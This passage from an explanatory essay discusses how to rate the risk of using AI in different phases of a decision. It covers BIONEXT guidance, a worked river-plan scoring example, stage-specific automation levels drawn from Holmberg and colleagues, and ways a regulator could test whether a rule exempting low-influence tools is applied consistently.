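### Scoring each phase of a decision

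BIONEXT, a European research project on biodiversity, rates the risk of using AI in the different phases of a decision analysis. Its guidance on the website Oppla describes three levels. At the lowest, checking and critical review are usually enough. At the middle level, people should use AI cautiously and validate its outputs carefully. At the highest, strong human oversight is essential.

The guidance links each stage to different risks. When AI retrieves evidence or does calculations, the main danger is technical, such as an invented fact or an arithmetic error. When it helps to define the problem or find out what people want, it may leave out some of the people affected or make them feel the result is not theirs. When it compares options or recommends a policy, it may hide value judgements and make it unclear who is accountable.

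According to the guidance, AI is safest and most useful for explaining, brainstorming and communicating, and riskiest when it influences one of four "foundations": how people frame the problem, interpret the evidence, decide which values count, and choose what to do. Framing comes first, so the risk does not simply rise as a decision progresses.

Suppose a town is choosing between two plans for a river and asks a chatbot what the plans should achieve. The chatbot suggests flood protection and wildlife but leaves out the farmers along the bank. The table gives invented scores out of 10 and weights every aim equally.

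| Plan | Flood protection | Wildlife | Farmland | Total without farmland | Total with farmland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Plan A wins if nobody adds farmland to the list, and Plan B wins if somebody does, so engineers could estimate the flood risk perfectly and still recommend the wrong plan. *Understanding Risk* (1996) made the same case for consulting affected people before an assessment begins. Article 6(3) would be less likely to catch this mistake, because the annex covers only listed uses, most of which concern decisions about individuals.

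The four foundations cover so much of a decision that calling them all risky does little to help the town choose where to spend its time. The town also has to recognise which phase it is in, which is difficult with a chatbot. Asking a chatbot to explain how rivers flood is low-risk, but if the reply ends with three possible plans, the chatbot has started to frame the decision.

### Setting automation separately for each stage

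A designer can use the four-stage model from aviation to avoid some of this confusion. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out that software could gather all the information while a person does all the analysis. They argue that designers often automate a person's reasoning when they meant to support it.

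They describe several ways to automate less. One program asks the user questions to make her reflect on her own analysis. Another presents evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one. The hospital manager deciding whether to close a ward could have software collect the occupancy figures and set out the evidence on both sides, then make the choice herself, though she would still depend on the software to include January's figures.

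Many systems instead give a recommendation and then reasons for it. Some researchers try to counter this by making people record their own answer first. Holmberg and colleagues think this helps only partly, because the person still has to reconcile two separate analyses afterwards. They accept that a high level of automation may be best when little is at stake or time is short.

Their paper presents an argument but no experiment of its own. The aircraft icing and chess experiments support parts of that argument, but Endsley and Kaber found that sharing a stage with the machine can backfire, which is a reason for caution. A rule for one stage can also leave a gap at another. For example, the US directive on autonomous weapons governs the weapon but not the software that recommends the target.

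### How to test a sorting rule

All four approaches rest mostly on argument and expert opinion. A regulator could start by testing whether different people classify the same tool in the same way. Suppose two assessors examine the same 100 recruitment tools, each exempt 80, and agree on 70. That is barely better than chance, although it may make the rule seem to work fairly well. Two people who each exempted 80 tools at random would agree on about 68 (80% × 80% + 20% × 20%).

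Agreement would not show that the rule is right, because both assessors could wrongly exempt the same tool. Article 6(3) exempts tools on the assumption that they do not materially influence decisions. Researchers could test this directly by giving half of a group of recruiters the original CVs and the other half the searchable database, then comparing the shortlists. They could also plant errors in the database, such as missing degrees, and count how many qualified applicants each error removes.

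If the planted errors often changed the shortlist, the tool would have a material influence even though it never evaluates anyone. The regulator could then require suppliers to measure how often such tools lose information, without imposing every high-risk duty on them.
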